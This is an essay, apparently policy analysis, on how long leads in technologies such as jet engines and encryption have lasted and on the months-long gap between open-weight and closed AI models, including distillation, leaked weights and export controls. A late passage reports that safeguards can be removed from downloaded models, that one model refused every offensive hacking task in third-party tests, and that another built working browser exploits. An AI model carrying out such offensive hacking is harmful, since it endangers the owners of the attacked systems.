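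An earlier British sale went very differently. In 1946 the government let Rolls-Royce sell a few dozen jet engines to the Soviet Union, without a licence to manufacture them. Soviet engineers took them apart, and within two or three years they were mass-producing a copy for the MiG-15 fighter. China took more than thirty years to copy a more complicated engine, even with a licence. This is partly because the Soviet Union was better at making engines in 1946 than China was in 1976, but the comparison still suggests that legal permission was not the main obstacle.

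Russia gave China even closer help in the 1990s. It supplied whole assembly lines for the Su-27 fighter, and Russian engineers worked in the Chinese factories. China then built its own version of the aircraft with Chinese engines. At one point, according to Gilli and Gilli, those engines needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 hours for the Russian ones.

Tacit knowledge can therefore delay a follower for decades even without legal restrictions, but such restrictions can also cut off the supply of finished engines at once. Around the end of May 2025, the American government suspended exports of engines for Chinese airliners, including CFM's LEAP-1C, which powers the C919. The Air Current reported that the suspension also covered a smaller Chinese jet, and that both aircraft relied entirely on Western engines. Deliveries had resumed by 7 July (Bruno, *GE Confirms Engines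 Again Delivered To China*). De Alba (2025), in *US Lets GE Resume Jet Engine Exports to China's COMAC*, connects the reversal with Chinese concessions on rare earths, which also played a part in that month's reversal on AI chips.

China delivered 15 C919s in 2025, against an original target of 75, according to ch-aviation. The suspension lasted about six weeks, so it can't have caused most of the shortfall. The manufacturer was also short of workers and waiting for other foreign suppliers. But the suspension gave China another reason to finish its own engine, the CJ-1000A. Regulators may certify the engine in 2027 or 2028, according to *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026), an article for a Chinese news site. Analysts cited in *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* (Kok, 2026) expect mass production around 2030.

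Laws can also help protect tacit knowledge, for example by banning joint ventures or the hiring of foreign experts. Holderness and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive engineering knowledge from China and restricting its access to the most precise machine tools, which it still imports. GE Aerospace helped fund their study and would benefit from both measures. But companies don't always want such limits. In March 2026 the House China Select Committee (2026) objected to Safran's joint ventures with Chinese firms that also work for the Chinese armed forces. One venture makes parts for the casing around an engine, which are much easier to make than the core.

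China has made progress since Gilli and Gilli wrote. Its WS-10 engines have replaced Russian ones in new J-20s. China began developing a more powerful engine for the J-20, the WS-15, in the 1990s. But Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, found that the two upgraded J-20s identified at a rehearsal on 4 December still had WS-10s. It is unclear how many aircraft fly with the WS-15. Holderness and colleagues estimate that China has historically lagged by roughly 30 years in jet engines and about 15 years in the simpler turbines that power ships.

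### Comparing the five cases

| Technology | Who wanted to withhold it | What they restricted | How long the lead lasted | What ended or preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British textile machines | The government and cotton manufacturers, but not machine makers | Emigration of artisans until 1824, machine exports until 1843 | About 19 years before an American mill used similar machines; first place in cotton exports until the 1930s | Emigrants and smugglers spread the machines; scale and experience kept Britain ahead in trade |
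| Computers and machine tools | Western governments, above all the American one | Sales to the Soviet bloc until 1994 | About 8 years for one generation of computers; the overall gap never closed | Illegal sales narrowed the gap; weak Soviet industry helped to preserve it |
| Strong encryption | American intelligence agencies | Exports of strong products until 2000 | About 6 years for public-key cryptography | Independent discovery and foreign competitors ended it |
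| Commercial satellites | The US Congress | Satellites and their parts, mostly until 2014 | The American market share fell sharply within two years | European competition ended it, with some help from the rules |
| Jet engines | Western governments and engine makers | Military engines and the know-how behind civilian ones | Several decades, and it continues | Tacit knowledge and long experience preserve it, with some help from the law |

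How long a country's companies stay ahead in a technology seems to depend more on whether a buyer, or a competitor working alone, can learn to make the product than on how strict the export rules are. Encryption and satellites both spent years under arms-export rules, and foreign companies still caught up. Airlines in most countries could buy jet engines freely, yet the engine makers stayed ahead. Anyone who understood the mathematics could write an encryption program, but owning an engine teaches an airline very little about how to make one.

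Commercial value helped some technologies spread and helped keep others restricted. It funded the foreign encryption and satellite companies that took American customers, as the diffusion thesis predicts. It also gave the engine makers decades of paid experience and a reason to guard what they learned. But the withholding thesis predicts that firms and governments will restrict a technology together, and that happened consistently only with engines. In the other cases, the companies that made the product mostly wanted to sell it, and some broke the law to do so.

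Five selected cases are not enough to establish a general rule. They are well known partly because the restrictions caused scandals or lobbying campaigns, and the lead is measured in years in some cases and by market share in others. The technologies that were easiest to copy also had the most foreign suppliers, so the cases can't show whether ease of copying or foreign supply did more to end a lead.

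The historical record may also omit secrets that governments and companies kept successfully. In 1974, IBM researchers designing an encryption standard discovered a powerful way to attack such systems, now called differential cryptanalysis. After discussing it, IBM and the NSA kept the method secret for 16 years, until two Israeli researchers rediscovered it and published it in 1990. IBM confirmed only in 1994 that it had known about the method since 1974. If nobody had rediscovered it, historians might still not know about the secret.

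## How long have leads in AI lasted so far?

Researchers estimate that leads in AI have lasted months. Most of them compare the best open-weight model with the best closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. By comparison, the lead in jet engines has lasted for decades, and British intelligence kept public-key cryptography secret for about six years.

### Measuring the gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on an index of AI ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

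The length of a lead depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until someone publishes a better model, so headlines giving a gap of two months and three months can both be correct about the same model.

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the leading models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its own index. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found a gap of three months, or 7 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a gap of 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks the models can complete.

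Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares them on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the closed models just below and above it, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The comparison also dates from October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

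Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests on slightly older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier through most of 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed.

| Source | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
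| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

The measured lead of closed models over open ones can depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the index Raschka uses, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed models, because it matched OpenAI's GPT-4o when it came out in July 2024, 71 days after GPT-4o. But SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks and found that the same Llama model had only just caught up with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. On that average, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 came out in December, seven months after GPT-4o's launch.

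Predictions of the gap have been less accurate than measurements of it. Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trend in a popular chart and found that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026. It also found that the average lag across 18 benchmarks was holding at about five months, which was a good reason to doubt that date. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought in July that Kimi K3 could narrow the gap to weeks. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released.

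A leading company's lead over its nearest closed competitor is much shorter. Mantell and Stewart report that in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's general index with 169 points, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. If 8 points correspond to four months of progress, Google was about six weeks behind. Fable 5.2 then set a new record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

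### What the measurements leave out

Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April, two months before it released Fable 5 publicly. Raschka's figure of 177 days for Ergo starts from the release of Fable 5. If Mythos Preview would have scored as high, the figure would be 240 days, counted from April. Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, so the gap between the best private models could be larger or smaller than the gap between public ones.

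Some developers may also train their models for the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Developers can train on material close to a public test, deliberately or by accident, but this is much harder when they haven't seen the questions. The private benchmarks may also test skills in which open models are weaker, so training for the tests may not explain the whole difference.

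A small experiment at Epoch AI supports this. Its researchers gave six leading models only one attempt at each of 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. No model reliably met Epoch AI's standards.

Anyone who has a model's weights also needs the computers to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each they take up 2,800 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip holds 80, so a user needs 35 such chips just to load one copy. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot, K3's developer, stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them all.

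Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. If two countries had equally good models but one had seven times the computing power, that country could run roughly seven times as many copies, even though both countries' models would score the same on an index of ability.

Adoption is the hardest part to measure, because nobody can count what people do with a model on their own machines. Adoption may favour the followers in some kinds of work. Mozilla found that an open model scored two points below Fable 5 on one index at 30 percent of the price, and many customers will accept that trade. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automation, while closed developers may improve faster in some areas by training directly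 on user feedback. It also predicts that the best closed models will keep making more valuable tasks possible, which would leave open models always catching up.

### How followers learn

Leading AI developers published much of what their followers know. In 2017 researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it within a year. The leading American companies now publish less, but Chinese developers still publish a lot and learn from one another as well as from the leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, closely followed the design that DeepSeek had published for V3.

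Other developers can alter and build on a model once its weights are published, but the weights don't give them the means to make the next one. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data.

Followers also work out unpublished methods for themselves. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1, its first reasoning model, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google all showed reasoning models within months of o1's announcement in September 2024. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind o1 when it came out in January 2025, and DeepSeek published its method. OpenAI's announcement had helped these followers, so their discoveries were not fully independent.

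Researchers who leave a company take know-how that isn't in published papers. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and two years later it released the first Claude model on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-4. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate in the United States and worked with Google researchers on language models before starting the company in Beijing. Both companies gained the ability to make models, which is the highest level of access. They also needed money and chips, so a few departures aren't enough to create a competitor.

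Theft has the thinnest public record, which probably understates it because a company may never discover a theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was planning a business in China. The files concerned how to train models and did not contain model weights. The best-known leaks of weights came through people who already had permission to use them. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. A year later an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an early model that the French company had shared with that customer.

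### How much does distillation pass on?

Distillation is the channel American companies complain about most. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, and it repeated the charge to a House committee in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic complained about fraudulent accounts and attributed over 13 million of their exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

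In a September 2025 *Nature* article on R1, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model could have learned from them indirectly. The article predates Anthropic's complaint and doesn't address it. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter without the accusers' account records and the training data of the accused.

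*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested how much ability open models gain from training on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the results rated the new models about as good as ChatGPT, but the models had mostly picked up its style. On tasks that the copied answers didn't cover, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

DeepSeek got better results when it trained a mid-sized open model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition for schools, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. When DeepSeek instead had the same Alibaba model learn by trial and error, the model solved 47 percent.

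Both results make sense if distillation can improve a particular skill but can't replace the broad training it builds on. DeepSeek also owned the teacher model, R1, so it could use all of R1's written-out reasoning, which a competitor would lack. OpenAI, for example, hides o1's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive position.

The amount of distillation that Anthropic alleges is large enough to matter, at least for MiniMax and Moonshot, but distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese models are close. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score, which left little time to collect answers from a new model, train on them and test the result. Answers from older models may have helped more. DeepSeek concluded that surpassing today's best models would still take stronger basic training and more computing power.

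### Why a steady lead can mean a growing gap

The gap in ability can grow while the gap in months stays the same. Suppose that the longest task a leading model can usually complete doubles every *d* months, and that followers are *g* months behind. The leader's tasks are then longer by a factor of

*2^(g/d)*

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months (*d*), and that open models are 4.4 months behind (*g*). At those rates, the best closed model can do tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can, so when the closed model can do a twelve-hour task, the open one can do a task of about seven hours. The table shows what happens if everyone speeds up and the followers stay 4.4 months behind.

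| Doubling time | How much longer the leader's tasks are |
|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times |
| 2.75 months | 3.0 times |
| 1.4 months | About 9 times |

Measuring a lead in months is useful to a government estimating how long a restriction will hold, but someone who has to defend a computer network this week cares more about the difference in ability between AI models.

The lead in months stays constant only if followers speed up as much as the leader, which is likely when the speed-up comes from a method they can copy. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which several developers had learned to build within months of o1. Mozilla finds that open models have a doubling time of 3.9 months, shorter than that of closed models. If both trends continued, open models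 would catch up in about eleven months, but Dborin's chart gives reason not to rely on this projection.

### Could the leaders pull away?

AI that speeds up AI research could help the leader more than its followers, because the leader has the best model first. But AI speeds up research as a whole less than it speeds up coding. Suppose coding is half of a researcher's work and AI multiplies the amount of code by eight. Under one standard economic formula, the researcher's total output rises to 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its earlier level, because extra code only partly makes up for the work that AI hasn't sped up. Progress may increase even less if experiments have to wait for chips.

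In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It made the estimate after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic and about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, although other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

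Anthropic has promised to take extra precautions once AI makes progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

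The length of a lead depends on whether competitors have sped up too. METR's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Suppose competitors were improving at 1.4 times the old rate and Anthropic at 1.9. In a year, Anthropic would make 22.8 months' worth of progress at the old rate and its competitors 16.8. If they had started level, Anthropic would be ahead by 6 months' worth of progress, which its competitors would need 4.3 months to make up.

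The public models don't show Anthropic pulling ahead. OpenAI was level with Anthropic on Epoch AI's index in October, a year into the period METR examined. METR offers two other explanations for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic could still be pulling ahead with models it keeps internal, and METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Mowshowitz also reads the assessment as finding no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further.

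Limits on access could also lengthen leads by leaving competitors with less to distil. In the lead equation, these limits lower *k*, while automated research raises *p*. But the measurements since the limits began show no clear lengthening. Raschka's figure at release was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, and the cybersecurity gap measured by AISI had been shrinking, though Epoch AI's average gap grew from three months to four. The effect may not have shown up yet, because a model released months after Anthropic limited its best models in April could have been trained before then.

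### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Moonshot's shortage of chips gives it a practical reason to publish K3's weights. Krywko explains that companies can then run K3 on their own computers, so the model can reach far more users than Moonshot could serve. Foreign customers who would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company can run the model themselves. Like any developer that trails the leaders, Moonshot also has little lead to protect.

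Publishing model weights also suits China's government, whose AI plans encourage open-source development. Foreign users who build on Chinese models depend less on American ones, though published weights make them much less dependent on China than a paid service would.

There are some signs that developers are becoming more guarded about publishing weights. Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models but sold its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. Moonshot planned to wait ten days between unveiling K3 and publishing its weights. A developer could stretch such a delay to months and earn most of the early revenue without announcing that it had stopped being open. Mozilla's September ranking already has a category for models whose weights have been promised but not released.

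Financial incentives may also lead Chinese developers to stop releasing their model weights. Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares to the public in January 2026, and Moonshot has been preparing to do the same. Shareholders may ask why a company gives away a model that many people want to pay for. Withholding the weights becomes more valuable as a developer's models get closer to the best closed ones.

The Chinese government could also intervene. It already restricts exports of some AI technology, and in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms of the kind TikTok uses to its control list. But so far the main publishers have kept publishing. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro this autumn, when both were close enough to the leaders to have something to lose by publishing.

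### What controls can do once weights are public

American export rules generally don't cover software that its owner has made freely available, and the Biden administration's short-lived controls on model weights applied only to closed models. Even a stricter law would face the same problem as the old encryption rules, because copies of a published model are already abroad.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One is the moment before a model is published. The United States could forbid Amazon to publish a model like Ergo, but it could not stop Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models are better or about as good. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it. A ban on using Chinese weights in the United States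 would deprive American businesses of cheap models that everyone else could still run.

Chips are a more promising chokepoint because a large model needs dozens of them to run even one copy, and thousands to serve a whole economy or train a successor. Controls on chips can therefore limit how much a rival gets from weights it already has. But some chips get through the controls. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Stewart also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, so each smuggled chip delivers more AI performance over time.

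Chip controls do almost nothing to stop a small group of attackers who can rent the computing power they need. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Safeguards also offer little protection, because users can remove them from a downloaded model, and some models have few in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received.

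In October 2026, six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the best open-weight model scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, still below Mythos Preview's 165. Defenders with access therefore had at least six months to fix flaws before anyone could download an equally capable model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, was too early in concluding in June that limiting access to the strongest closed models no longer made much difference. Anthropic's closed competitors moved faster than open-weight developers, and GPT-6 Astra had already reached 171. How long a restriction on one company's model is useful thus also depends on what other companies choose to sell.
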